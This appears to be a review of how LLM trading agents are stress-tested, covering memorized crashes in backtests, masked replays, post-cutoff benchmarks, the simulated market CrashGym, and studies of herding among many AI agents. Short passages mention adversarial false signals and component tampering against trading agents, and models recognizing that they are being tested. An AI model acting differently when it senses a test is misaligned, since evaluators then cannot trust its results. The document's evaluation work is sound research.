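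In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared the agents' returns in the middle of 2021, which the training data covered, with their returns in the second half of 2024, which it did not. The market rose by 13.8% in one period and 13.4% in the other, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one. The paper's introduction overstates this drop as a collapse to "a statistical zero", since 28% to 50% of the return remained. One period on each side of the cutoff is also limited evidence, and neither period was a crash.

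In another test, Li and colleagues altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing news or replacing prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same, which they attribute to memory. But an agent that always recommends buying would keep all its predictions without remembering anything. Their direct questions are more convincing evidence of memory. Three leading models answered 2,000 questions about past prices and market moves and scored between 85% and 93% on average, depending on the type of question.

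A model can remember a period without its memory affecting its trades. The companion study *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tests this on 598 earnings announcements and 409 days on which a stock fell at least 3% after bad news. Each agent decided once with the company's name and dates visible and once with them hidden. The table combines the study's results with a memory test from rta-bench-1.

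| Task | When memory could help | When it could help less or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking stocks by their 20-day moves, given no data (GPT-5.6 Luna, correlation with actual moves) | 0.69 in 2022 | 0.25 after the training cutoff |
| Guessing whether a stock would beat the market on its earnings, given only name and dates (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 59.2% right before the cutoff | 53.3% right after it |
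| Profit per earnings announcement, names visible (agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash) | +0.326% before the cutoff | −0.255% after it |
| Warning which falling stocks would fall further in 2020 (agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.73 with names | 0.57 without names |

The last row matters most for a crash test. It gives the chance that the agent issued a stronger warning for a stock that went on to fall another 10% than for one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The agent did little better than that when the names were hidden, but an evaluator who left them visible would have concluded that it was useful at spotting danger.

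Memory did not raise every result. The other three models that traded all the announcements earned about the same whether or not they saw names. In rta-bench-1's weekly trading, showing names raised the average return by only 1.3 points, mostly because the agents held more stock. Wang's two studies use the same stocks and price data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

In the companion study, an agent's behaviour also depended heavily on the question it was asked. With names hidden, the Gemini-based agent judged 356 of 385 sudden falls too large and bought after 93% of all the drops. Yet Gemini was one of the two models that sold most of their stocks during the replayed crash of 2020. A developer should therefore replay the exact prompt and decision schedule that customers will use. Good results from buying after falls are also suspect, because the recorded market recovered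 and the list includes only stocks that survived.

### Four remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to hide the names and dates. In its blind runs, rta-bench-1 replaces company names with codes such as S01 and dates with day numbers, and starts every price at 100. It also masks the names of well-known executives and products in the headlines. But Wang concedes that a model may still recognize a famous crash from its price movements. Few markets have lost a third of their value in 23 days and reached a new high by August. After a blind run, an evaluator could at least ask the model which year it thinks it traded. Hiding names also removes information that the agent would have in real use, such as whether a falling company is a bank or an airline.

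TradeArena's masked replays hide less from the models, replacing calendar dates with step numbers. Xue ran four models through the 2022 fall in technology stocks and the 2023 American regional bank shock, with 12 decisions in each replay. The models lost between 1.8% and 5.3% in the 2022 replay and gained between 0.7% and 1.8% in the 2023 replay.

Those returns are weak evidence about the models, because the models' orders first passed through a risk gate. The gate is a hard limit enforced by ordinary software outside the AI model, and it cut back orders that were too large or too concentrated. In the 2022 replay, its changes amounted to more than 90% of the exposure in GPT-5.5's orders. The model lost 2.7% whether it received true reports about the gate's interventions, false ones or none. During the bank shock, models also tried to buy pairs of banks whose shares moved together, as if these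 were separate bets. The replay is therefore more useful for testing the gate and for showing what the models would have tried without it.

A more technical remedy subtracts the memory while the model is writing. Li and colleagues run the model twice for each next word. One run sees the full market data, and the other sees only the company and date, with an instruction to recall what happened. The method, FinCAD, then combines the scores that the two runs give each possible word:

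adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

The strength α rises when the model is unusually confident about that date. Suppose that in February 2020 the data give "sell" a score of 2.0 and "hold" 1.5, while memory gives "sell" 3.0 and "hold" 0. With α at 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.5 for "sell" and 2.25 for "hold", so the chance of "sell" falls from 62% to 32%.

In tests on five small models and five large companies, FinCAD cut one model's average return for 2010 to 2020 by 67.1%. It also raised the correlation between eleven models' rankings on old data and their rankings in 2025 from 0.779 to 0.846. The improvement is modest, and some memory probably remains. The method also needs the model's raw scores, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide. The subtraction also changes the agent, so the version tested is not the one customers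 will use.

Developers can also train a model only on text from before a certain date, so that it cannot recall later crashes. Wang cites a study that forecast stock returns with a text-reading model trained entirely on pre-1996 material. However, a firm that plans to deploy a 2026 model learns little about it by testing one whose training data ends in 2019, because the two will differ in much of what makes the newer model worth deploying, even if they share a prompt.

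The cleanest test uses only the period after training ended. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models this way on 20 large American stocks from March to June 2025. Buying and holding all the stocks gave a maximum drawdown of 15.2% and a final gain of 0.4%. Every model had a smaller drawdown, between 11.2% and 14.9%, and eight ended with a higher return.

Results were worse in a separate comparison covering January to April 2025, when the market fell. All the agents did worse than buying and holding, although they all did better from May to August, when the market rose. GPT-OSS-120B ranked last in the fall and first in the rise, so a ranking from good months may not predict performance in a crisis. The agents' smaller drawdowns may not reflect skill either, because the agents started in cash while the comparison portfolio was fully invested from the first day. StockBench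 also charges no trading costs and places no liquidity limits on orders, an especially generous assumption when the market is falling.

Testing agents only on events after their models' training cutoffs leaves very little data about crises. In Wang's companion study, only 75 main earnings announcements and 53 sharp falls came after all the models' cutoffs, and no agent reliably made money on either. If a crash like that of 2020 happened once every ten years on average, the chance of one in a model's first year after training would be only about one in ten. Once a crash occurs, the next generation of models is trained on data that includes it, so testing them this way requires another crash.

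### Prices that do not respond

An agent's orders do not affect the recorded prices in a replay, which would be a problem even if the agent had no memory of the past. The cost formula in rta-bench-1 charges an agent more for a large sale, but the next day's price is the same whatever the agent did.

The effect of an agent's trades on the market is negligible for one small account but not for many similar ones. In Wang's closer comparison, the agents with headlines held 90% of their money in stocks at the peak and 11% at the low, and lost 16.6% in between. A $100,000 account would have gone from $90,000 in stocks to about $9,000. If the whole loss came from stocks, its net sales were about $64,000. A million $10,000 accounts trading the same way would have sold $6.4 billion in 23 trading days. In a replay, those sales would not lower prices, trigger a trading halt or appear in headlines.

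For the same reason, a replay cannot show what a large trader would have earned by acting differently. It can show what one small account would have earned by selling a week earlier, because prices would have been almost the same, but it can't do this for a fund that sells a tenth of a company or a million agents that sell together.

The agent's tools also tend to keep working during replays. In rta-bench-1, the data arrive before every decision and valid orders fill the next morning. If a call to the model fails, the agent keeps its current portfolio. An evaluator could easily withhold prices or delay orders at the worst moment, but the test would then no longer replay the crash as recorded.

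### What live records add

Live trading shows some of what replays leave out. Barton and colleagues followed 3,505 accounts with agents that customers had set up, all using the same model, as they traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. On 1 March, 1,544 accounts bought the same token within an hour. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. In one wave of 438 sales, the median gap between orders was 9.5 seconds. Some overlap was inevitable with only 12 tokens on offer, but this is still direct evidence of herding among copies of a model.

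The second group of agents traded from June to August 2026, mostly with imaginary money at live prices, and could borrow to take positions larger than their stake. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six bands by how volatile the market was. In every band, the typical agent took positions five times its stake, so a move of about 20% in the wrong direction would wipe out the stake. The trading system forcibly closed 0.7% of positions in the calmest band and 4.3% in the most volatile.

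Instructions to be careful didn't solve this. When prompts required agents to calculate how far the price could move before a forced closure, agents that stated the figure had a higher rate of forced closures than those that didn't (5.8% against 1.2%). The customers' settings were a clearer sign of danger. Agents that followed recent price trends and traded at the highest frequency held about 11% of positions but accounted for 62% of forced closures. A developer could cap borrowing for this combination before any crisis. Real losses would probably have been worse, because the simulation applied no price penalty to large orders and closed failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange.

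A quota error also left 24 of the live system's 35 new positions in one 48-hour window without a protective order, which would have sold the position automatically at a set loss. This failure would not show up in a replay where every order reaches the simulator.

The record ends on 15 August 2026. The stockbroker Robinhood opened trading agents to millions of users in September, and on 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Wang's 2026 replay runs to 11 November, so it includes that day, but it can show only how six models would have traded at the recorded prices. Time-stamped orders from customers' accounts would show whether deployed agents sold together, how many orders failed to get through, and how often owners stepped in. Brokers are best placed to publish this data without naming anyone.

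Firms can also replay situations from their own live systems. Barton and colleagues captured 416 trading situations and gave them to three leading models. The models' decisions were almost identical in quality but varied widely in consistency. In a version that required a trade, one model changed its choice in 35% of situations when asked again, while the other two did so in 90% to 95%. A single replay of a crash would therefore be a poor guide to what the less consistent models would do next time.

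The same method works outside finance. Before releasing a new chatbot, a laboratory can take real conversations with the old one, remove the last reply from each and have the new model write a replacement. Using real messages should also reduce test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. But the conversations cover only situations that users have already been in. If no city has lost power while its residents relied on the chatbot, the logs contain no messages from a blackout. The replay also becomes unreliable after one reply, because the user's next recorded message responds to the old model. If the old model told someone to stay in a building and the new one tells them to leave, the logs don't show what that person would have written after leaving.

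## Altered and invented crashes as tests of trading agents

Replays are limited to crashes that happened, and a leading model's training data probably covers all of them. A synthetic stress scenario can avoid both problems. To create one, an evaluator either alters recorded prices or simulates a market from rules and makes it crash.

Invented events make an agent's memory of real years, such as 2020, much less useful. *To Trade or Not to Trade* (2025) tests trading agents on generated price paths with the statistical properties of real ones. A language model writes the news that goes with them, mixing real events with fictional cyberattacks and policy announcements.

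### Altering the record

In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered real cryptocurrency prices to test whether agents adapt when a market becomes harder to read. They ran 12 models under four conditions, including the unaltered prices. The score, from 0 to 100, combines the agent's return, its return relative to volatility, its share of winning trades and a penalty for maximum drawdown.

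| Condition | What changes | Average score of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 39.9 |
| Noisy | Random price errors of about 2%, occasional tripling of trading volume | 37.0 |
| Meta | Noise, altered trends and false breakouts, in which a price seems to leave its usual range and then returns | 39.8 |
| Adversarial | False versions of signals that many traders follow, such as a short-term average price crossing a long-term one | 40.1 |

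Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34.3 in every condition. Yuan and colleagues infer that these models followed a fixed strategy, probably trading very little or buying and holding. One of the seven, Grok 4.1 Fast, came second on the full benchmark, which also tests financial knowledge and reasoning. Letting Qwen3-32B, also one of the seven, reason for longer raised its trading score by only 0.3 points.

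The inference is plausible, but it is based on scores rather than the agents' orders. It also doesn't establish how much an agent would lose in a crash, which is the most important question. An agent that hardly trades would lose little, while one that buys and never sells would bear the full fall in prices. A developer who gets a flat score should check the trades before calling the agent robust.

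The other five models traded more actively. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored between 45.8 and 49.2 in every condition. Gemma3-27B had the best baseline score, 62.7, but fell to 34.2 with noisy prices, which accounts for most of the drop in the noisy average. It scored 55.2 in the adversarial condition, which was supposed to be harder. GPT-4o did better with false signals than without them. Each model ran only once, on a few trading tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

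The averages also suggest that the manipulation was weak, since seven of the 12 models scored higher in the adversarial condition than at baseline. A steady score under a weak attack doesn't show that an agent can resist a strong one, or that it fails to adapt, because there may have been little to adapt to. By contrast, *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to a single component of a trading agent could produce large drawdowns in a historical replay.

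None of TraderBench's conditions adds a crash. An evaluator could add one, for example by doubling every daily price fall in March 2020, but the headlines and trading volumes would still match the milder, real event. The altered prices would also stay the same whatever the agent did. This kind of test covers only unfamiliar inputs, one of the four ways a crisis differs from ordinary use.

### A market built to crash

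Testing decisions that change the market requires a market that responds to them. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a small one with a single asset and 96 time steps. The language model's role is more like that of an exchange's risk officer than a trader. It knows a crash is coming and must choose one of two interventions. Deleveraging makes a heavily indebted trader sell half its position while the market is still calm. A liquidity backstop keeps a standing offer to buy 40 lots, the units in which the asset trades.

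The simulation centres on a limit order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that an exchange keeps. A simulated market maker, a dealer who always offers both to buy and to sell, posts offers at 40 price levels on each side, one tick (the smallest possible price step) apart. A large sale uses up the offers to buy one level at a time, starting with the best, so it pushes the price down further when each level holds fewer lots. The other traders also follow rules. Some trade at random, one buys when the asset is cheap, one follows the trend, and one has borrowed heavily to buy.

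At step 8, an outside account suddenly sells between 160 and 240 lots. There is no bad news, and the asset's underlying value stays at 10,000 ticks. Three mechanisms can turn this sale into a crash. The numbers below are illustrative but lie within the ranges Lu and colleagues used.

To model the lasting price impact of a sale, the market maker permanently lowers the centre of its quotes. The shift in ticks is 40 times the number of lots sold, divided by the total lots in its ten best initial bid levels. If each level holds 40 lots and the shock is a sale of 200 lots, the shift is 40 × 200 ÷ 400 = 20 ticks.

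**Withdrawn liquidity.** The market maker also offers less when the price has fallen or is moving quickly:

lots per level = normal lots × max(0.25, 1 − β × stress ÷ κ)

Stress is the price's fall since just before the shock plus the size of its latest move, both in half-ticks. The strength β and the scale κ vary between simulated markets. If the price is 30 ticks down, including 6 in the last step, stress is 60 + 12 = 72. With β at 0.4 and κ at 48, the market maker multiplies its usual 40 lots per level by 1 − 0.4 × 72 ÷ 48 = 0.4 and offers 16.

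**Forced sales.** Suppose the indebted trader started with 104,000 in cash and bought 200 lots at 10,000, ignoring fees. At 9,970 it has lost 6,000, so its own stake falls to 98,000. If the exchange requires a stake of at least 5% of the position's value, the trader needs 0.05 × 200 × 9,970 = 99,700. It is 1,700 short and must sell a set fraction of its holdings, which is 100 lots if the fraction is one half.

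That sale would use up offers to buy at three price levels if each level held 40 lots, and would reach the seventh level if each held 16. The lower price adds to the stress, so the market maker withdraws further. A trader that sells a smaller fraction, or starts further below the requirement, may have to sell again at a price lowered by its first sale.

### Exact regret

Replays lack counterfactuals, so Lu and colleagues run the simulation once with each of the two interventions. They calculate each random number from its place in the simulation, such as the step and the trader, instead of taking the next number from a running sequence. An extra trade therefore doesn't shift later random numbers. The same random buy and sell decisions occur in both runs, so any difference in the outcome comes from the intervention.

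This makes it possible to calculate regret, the gap in loss between the agent's choice and the best available one. The simulator gives each intervention a loss based on how far and how long the price stays below its level before the shock, plus the intervention's trading costs. If the best choice is deleveraging, with a loss of 300, an agent that picks the backstop, with a loss of 312, has a regret of 12. Lu and colleagues average each loss over eight runs with different random inputs, so the regret is exact for those runs but only an estimate for all the runs the same market could produce.

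Some agents could run experiments on a test copy of the market, with separate random inputs, before choosing. The others had only a description of the possible mechanisms and a summary of runs without a shock, much like an agent whose deployment history contains no crisis.

The main study used 24 new markets, with two decisions per market in each condition. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model with a complete record.

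| What the agent could use | Mean regret | Best intervention chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Description and shock-free summary only | 8.878 | 30 of 48 |
| The same, plus experiments that always returned results from one unrelated market | 6.509 | 33 of 48 |
| The same, plus a full test copy | 3.785 | 37 of 48 |
| The same, plus a simpler test copy | 2.660 | 44 of 48 |

Access to the full test copy cut mean regret by 5.092, or 57%, with a 95% interval from 1.028 to 9.507. The true benefit could be small or nearly twice the estimate. Access helped in 13 markets, hurt in seven and made no difference in four. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in either direction about 7.5% of the time, according to a further check.

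The full test copy did 2.724 better than the control with unrelated results, but the interval runs from 0.972 worse to 6.263 better. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing any crash data, or from the routine of running experiments, rather than from evidence about the market in question.

Adding detail to the simulation did not clearly improve or worsen results. In the full copy, one trader shifts towards whichever of two strategies has recently made more money, while in the simpler copy it picks between them with fixed odds. Luna's mean regret was 1.126 lower with the simpler copy, even though the real test always used the full version, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

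Luna may also have made poor use of its experiments. In an earlier set of 24 markets, a rule that picked whichever intervention had done better in the full test copy was right 46 times out of 48, compared with 39 for Luna. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rule used the complete results while Luna saw summaries, but it suggests that a developer could get more from the test copy by letting a simple program make the final choice.

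Lu and colleagues planned the same comparison for two sibling models, Sol and Terra, but got only 20 and 16 complete pairs out of 48. An infrastructure failure blocked 91 of Sol's decisions, and 110 of Terra's 192 decisions came back empty. The study does not assign regret to the missing decisions or draw conclusions from the remaining pairs, which is sensible because most of Terra's failures occurred when it had tools. In a crisis test, though, a missing decision is also an outcome, and an evaluator could score it by running the market with no intervention. In the earlier markets, where every decision was complete, access to a test copy lowered mean regret for all four models tried.

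In CrashGym, unlike in TraderBench, the agent's choice changes the market. But CrashGym's tools keep working by design, and no other AI agents make the same choice. Its crashes are also fairly orderly, because the market maker always offers at least a quarter of its normal amount and never widens the gap between its buying and selling prices. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026), by contrast, each market maker cancels all its quotes once the market crosses that market maker's own volatility threshold, so buyers can disappear. An agent that does well in CrashGym has not faced such a crash.

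### Who decides which crashes to invent

Lu and colleagues decided what could go wrong in their market and how large each effect would be. Having a language model do this would save work and might produce ideas the designers had missed. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025, revised 2026) tested this approach on recessions in the G7 economies. Luna and a much smaller Llama model wrote scenarios from 30 handmade templates, and a separate program converted the scenarios' figures for growth, inflation and interest rates into portfolio losses.

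The templates gave ranges for how far growth should fall short of the official forecast. Luna's average at each level of severity was within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of the range, despite an instruction not to default to the middle. When Soleimani removed the ranges, the average shortfall shrank from 3.85 points to 2.20. Luna still labelled 95% of these milder scenarios "severe". All ten of the worst cases for the main portfolio came from a single template, about financial contagion from emerging markets, so a test without that template would have missed them while looking just as thorough.

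So a person still decided how severe the crises could be. Soleimani recommends using language models to write the story of a crisis and choose the industries it would hit, with a regulator or risk committee setting its size. That seems right, but someone must also check the numbers against the story. In most of the scenarios, the tone of the text had little to do with the size of the shock, so a committee that read only the text could approve a mild test of a frightening event. Soleimani also didn't compare the scenarios with expert ratings or real outcomes, so the study shows that they were consistent but doesn't establish whether they were realistic.

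Tests with simulated attackers also depend on their designer's choices. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a cryptocurrency's reserves in which AI traders and attackers generate new crises by interacting. But the main experiments use scripted agents instead of language models, and some shocks are preset, such as a 10% fall in the value of the reserves.

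### Do generators repeat the past?

A common objection is that a generator trained on past crises will only repeat them, and for statistical generators this is largely correct. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (2025) argues that synthetic data drawn from a small historical sample cannot remove the element of chance in that sample. If twenty years of prices contain one crash, a generator can produce a thousand crashes from them, but they will all be variations on that one.

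A generator can still make a known kind of crisis worse than any in the record. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, takes recorded combinations of risk factors and enlarges them:

new value = old value × sʷ, where w = log(1 + old value) ÷ log(1 + largest old value)

Suppose losses on one bad day are 99 in property and 9 in shipping. With s = 4, property has a weight of 1 and rises to 396. Shipping has a weight of log 10 ÷ log 100 = 0.5, so it only doubles, to 18. A factor at zero stays at zero. The change makes the property crisis much worse without turning it into a shipping crisis.

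Deo keeps the pattern because handpicked combinations of extreme shocks can be too implausible to guide a decision. In experiments on two model financial networks, the method recovered the pattern of large losses even where other generators produced no stressed cases. The method is useful for testing a trading agent that has seen only small falls, but it won't help test for an exchange outage if the record doesn't include one.

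Language models are less tied to one data set, since they were trained on accounts of many kinds of disaster and can combine them. But the scenarios they invent may be too similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models converge on the same ideas, and sometimes the same sentences, when answering open-ended requests. In reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas met the original study's threshold for convergence. Better prompting also made answers more diverse. The paper leaves open whether the effect is real.

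Neither study tested crash scenarios, but the practical advice either way is to vary the prompts and to ask a few people who have worked through real crashes to write templates. Both take little effort. Soleimani warns that if many institutions use similar prompts and models, their scenario libraries may converge. Their agents would then share blind spots, which is particularly dangerous when the agents trade in the same market.

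### What a failure proves

An invented crash can show how an agent fails because the developer can remove a suspected cause, such as forced sales, which nobody can do with the real crash of March 2020. If an agent chooses the backstop in a market where forced sales are causing the damage, the developer can switch them off and see whether the choice still loses money.

Such a test does not show how likely the failure is, because its designers choose the mix of markets. CrashGym's markets were split equally among those with forced sales only, withdrawn liquidity only, both and neither. An agent with a mean regret of 13 when both are present and 1 otherwise would average 4 in this mix. Across real crashes, it would average about 1.1 if both were present in 1% of them and 11.8 if both were present in 90%.

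It also cannot show that the list of mechanisms is complete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) divides events into those already observed, those imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Writing more scenarios moves events out of the last group, but no one can count how many remain.

Even when an agent clearly fails, the simulator may be the cause. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), on simulated online communities, makes the general point that causal results hold only for the simulated world unless the simulator responds to interventions as the real one does. Defenders of simulation reply that a simulator only needs to be good enough for the decision it informs. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) proposes certifying a simulator for a declared use, based on how well it responds to the actions the tested system takes. *DT²* (2026) gives this some experimental support. Simulators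 trained to rank candidate decisions correctly did so better, but were slightly less realistic.

This reply is convincing where someone can check the order of the decisions. CrashGym's simpler copy was good enough to predict the full simulation, but no one has compared either with a real crash. The method in *DT²* can also inherit errors when the recorded data cover the candidate decisions poorly, as they usually do before a first crisis.

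A developer can still find out which assumptions matter by changing the doubtful ones and running the comparison again. The indebted trader might sell a tenth of its position instead of half, or the market maker might leave. If the same intervention works best every time, making those assumptions more realistic is unlikely to change the decision. If the best intervention changes when the market maker leaves, the developer should measure how quickly real dealers withdrew in past crashes before letting the agent choose alone.

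## Simulations of many AI agents in one financial system under stress

CrashGym placed a single AI agent in its market, so it could not test for herding. Agents that run on the same model, read the same news or follow the same risk rule are likely to sell together, even if each does well alone.

Individual mistakes matter little to a market if they are independent, because they mostly cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for what remains. Take N agents whose errors each have variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between any two. Then:

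variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N

If a million agents make independent errors, their average error is typically a thousandth of a single agent's error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically 71% of a single agent's error, and adding more agents barely reduces it. An evaluator who tests only one agent can measure the variance of its errors (σ²) but not the correlation between agents' errors (ρ).

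### A run on a simulated fund

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested AI investors alone and then in a group. The European Central Bank's research bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes the results.

The game concerns a mutual fund with 50 investors. Thirty are AI agents, which decide at the same time whether to redeem their shares or stay. The other 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that money, and the loss falls on those who stay. If W agents redeem, staying pays:

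2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

Here θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, 1.0 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 do, so an agent should stay only if it expects fewer than 20 others to redeem. Redeeming is always better below θ = 0.5, and staying is always better from about 0.77 upwards. In between, the best choice depends on how many others redeem.

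Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI agent. The Q-learning agents, which used a simple form of reinforcement learning, kept a running score for each choice over 500,000 practice rounds. The other agents were copies of DeepSeek's language model R1-0528, which read a description of the game, reasoned about it and answered once.

When tested alone, both kinds of agent switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.5, the efficient point. In a group of 30, the Q-learning agents all switched together at about 0.56. In a version with default risk, the fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This left the average payoff unchanged, but the Q-learning agents redeemed together even when the economy was so strong that staying was better whatever the others did.

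This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Each time an agent stays, it updates its score for staying:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × payoff

Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems. Staying pays 2 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, or 1.6 on average. If an agent's score for staying is correct at 1.6, five defaults in a row lower it to 0.94, which is less than the 1 the agent gets by redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only one in 3,125, but training is long enough for this to happen. The agent then stays only during random experiments, which become rarer as training goes on, so it has little chance to correct the score. Each agent that redeems also lowers the payoff for those that stay.

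The language models never redeemed when the economy was strong, and default risk hardly affected them. They were much less predictable in the middle range. At θ = 0.55, even with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero, some copies expected the rest to stay, while others assumed the rest would leave and left too. They calculated almost perfectly how many redemptions would make leaving worthwhile, but disagreed about whether that many would happen.

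When each copy received a slightly different private estimate of θ, their reasoning agreed, and all of them planned to redeem if their estimate fell below a threshold. This made the group more predictable, but at θ = 0.55, 16 of the 30 still redeemed, although everyone would have earned more if all had stayed. Some copies recognized the problem as a "global game", a standard model in economics. Copies might agree less in a run on a real fund, which does not come with a payoff formula.

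The bulletin attributes the contrast to AI architecture, a broad conclusion to draw from one language model and one simple learning algorithm. A firm could train a language model further on its trading profits. Such an agent might reason about other investors and still learn to avoid staying invested. The experiment did not test this combination.

### Do language models herd?

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much language models herd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, used language models to repeat a 2009 experiment on finance professionals. An asset worth 50 may change in value to 0 or 100. Traders act in turn, and each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee used 32 AI traders and averaged the responses of four models.

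In the version where following the crowd could be profitable, the human professionals fully followed their own signals in 51% of decisions and herded in 6%. The models followed theirs in 97% and never herded, but herding would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions. They avoided herding largely by ignoring useful information. For example, after four purchases and one sale, the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to sell if its signal was bad because it valued the asset at 30, but the asset was worth 83 once the earlier trades were taken into account.

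When Hansen and Lee guided the models to maximize profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Customers compare returns, so developers have good reason to write instructions that produce herding, which makes the first result less reassuring.

An unfamiliar presentation also changed the models' behaviour. When green meant good news and red meant bad, they followed their signals in 99% of decisions. When the colours were swapped, they did so in 51%, and in another 25% they planned to buy on bad news and sell on good.

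Ross and colleagues found more similarity among models, especially capable ones. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each response that a gap between price and true value could explain, and measured how closely the remaining parts matched. Pairs of more capable models matched more closely, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Even the average of a very large group of models would still have about half the variance of a single model.

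The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The scenarios also varied recent trends and analysts' views. Capable models may have matched each other partly because they read these clues in the same sensible way, while weaker models responded more erratically.

Ross and colleagues also put agents in a simulated market with a single asset. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced random traders. Then every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Each of these markets used only one of the three language models tested, so the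 results show the danger of shared bad information but not whether mixing models would help.

Differences in design help reconcile the studies. Hansen and Lee gave each trader its own signal and counted herding only when a trader ignored that signal. Ross and colleagues gave everyone the same commentary and measured whether their actions matched. Agents that trust their own information therefore protect the first market from herding, but they damage the second because they all act on the same commentary. Copies of a commercial trading agent are probably closer to the second case, since they often receive the same prices and headlines.

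Agents can also behave similarly when each makes good decisions. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models traded in markets where people usually create bubbles. The models kept prices near the true value, but their final portfolios varied less in value than people's did. Differences between model generations may also explain some of the disagreement about herding. Running Hansen and Lee's experiment with current models, once with independent signals and once with a shared one, would help separate these explanations.

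### AI-managed household portfolios

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates households whose AI agents invest in 20 large American stocks, which gives the agents more choices than a market with one asset would. The agents follow programmed rules instead of running language models. Each agent's opinion of the stocks combines a part common to all models, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to the client.

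Automatic risk checks then adjust the portfolios every day. Thirty percent of agents halve their stock holdings once a client has lost 15%. Half of agents limit volatility, and their rule works roughly like this:

share of stocks kept = 20% ÷ estimated yearly market volatility, up to a maximum of 100%

The volatility estimate gives the latest day a weight of 6%. If the estimate is 16% when the market falls 5% in a day, it rises to 25%, and a client with $60,000 in stocks sells about $11,600. If other agents' sales deepen the fall to 6%, the estimate reaches 28% and the same client sells about $17,100. Every agent with this rule calculates the same volatility, so they all sell more.

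Kohli measures the damage as the five-day market fall, caused by the agents alone, that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall grows from 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. These numbers depend on the model's assumption that prices fall with the square root of unabsorbed sales. Ordinary volatility hardly changes, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the problem.

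Automatic checks and fast trading made these falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as under an older type of automated adviser, which has identical opinions but reviews each client about once a month, on staggered dates. The size of this effect is uncertain, with an estimate of 1.82 plus or minus 0.79 when agents manage 5% of the market.

Replacing the actual mix of chatbot providers with ten equal providers did not reduce market-wide selling in the simulation. One provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and at that concentration, the opinions of any number of clients vary about as much as those of two independent investors. But opinions in the simulation mostly move money from one stock to another, so a shared opinion crowds clients into the same companies without making them leave the market. Concentration mattered much more when one provider's model received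 false information. The resulting fall was 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents and 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers.

This does not really contradict Ross and colleagues, whose market had no other stock to buy. Kohli also uses their estimate of the correlation between models, so the two studies are not fully independent. If real models all rated stocks in general as dangerous, they could cause more market-wide selling than Kohli's simulation suggests.

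Kohli also tested three safeguards together. Agents spread trades over five days, different clients had different risk thresholds, and a hard cap applied to total agent trading on days when it became too large. The combination reduced the size of the 1% falls by 63% at no measurable cost to clients. Varying the thresholds alone reduced it by 52%.

The model can also replay past crises with AI agents added. The agents' sales move prices, which avoids one weakness of ordinary historical replay.

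| Crisis | Largest fall without agents | Effect of agents managing 10% of the market | Effect with the three safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, near-collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper | 0.7 points deeper |
| 2008, global financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower | 1.1 points shallower |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper | 0.3 points deeper |
| 2020, COVID crash | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper | 2.5 points deeper |
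| 2022, falling market | 17.8% | No clear change | No clear change |

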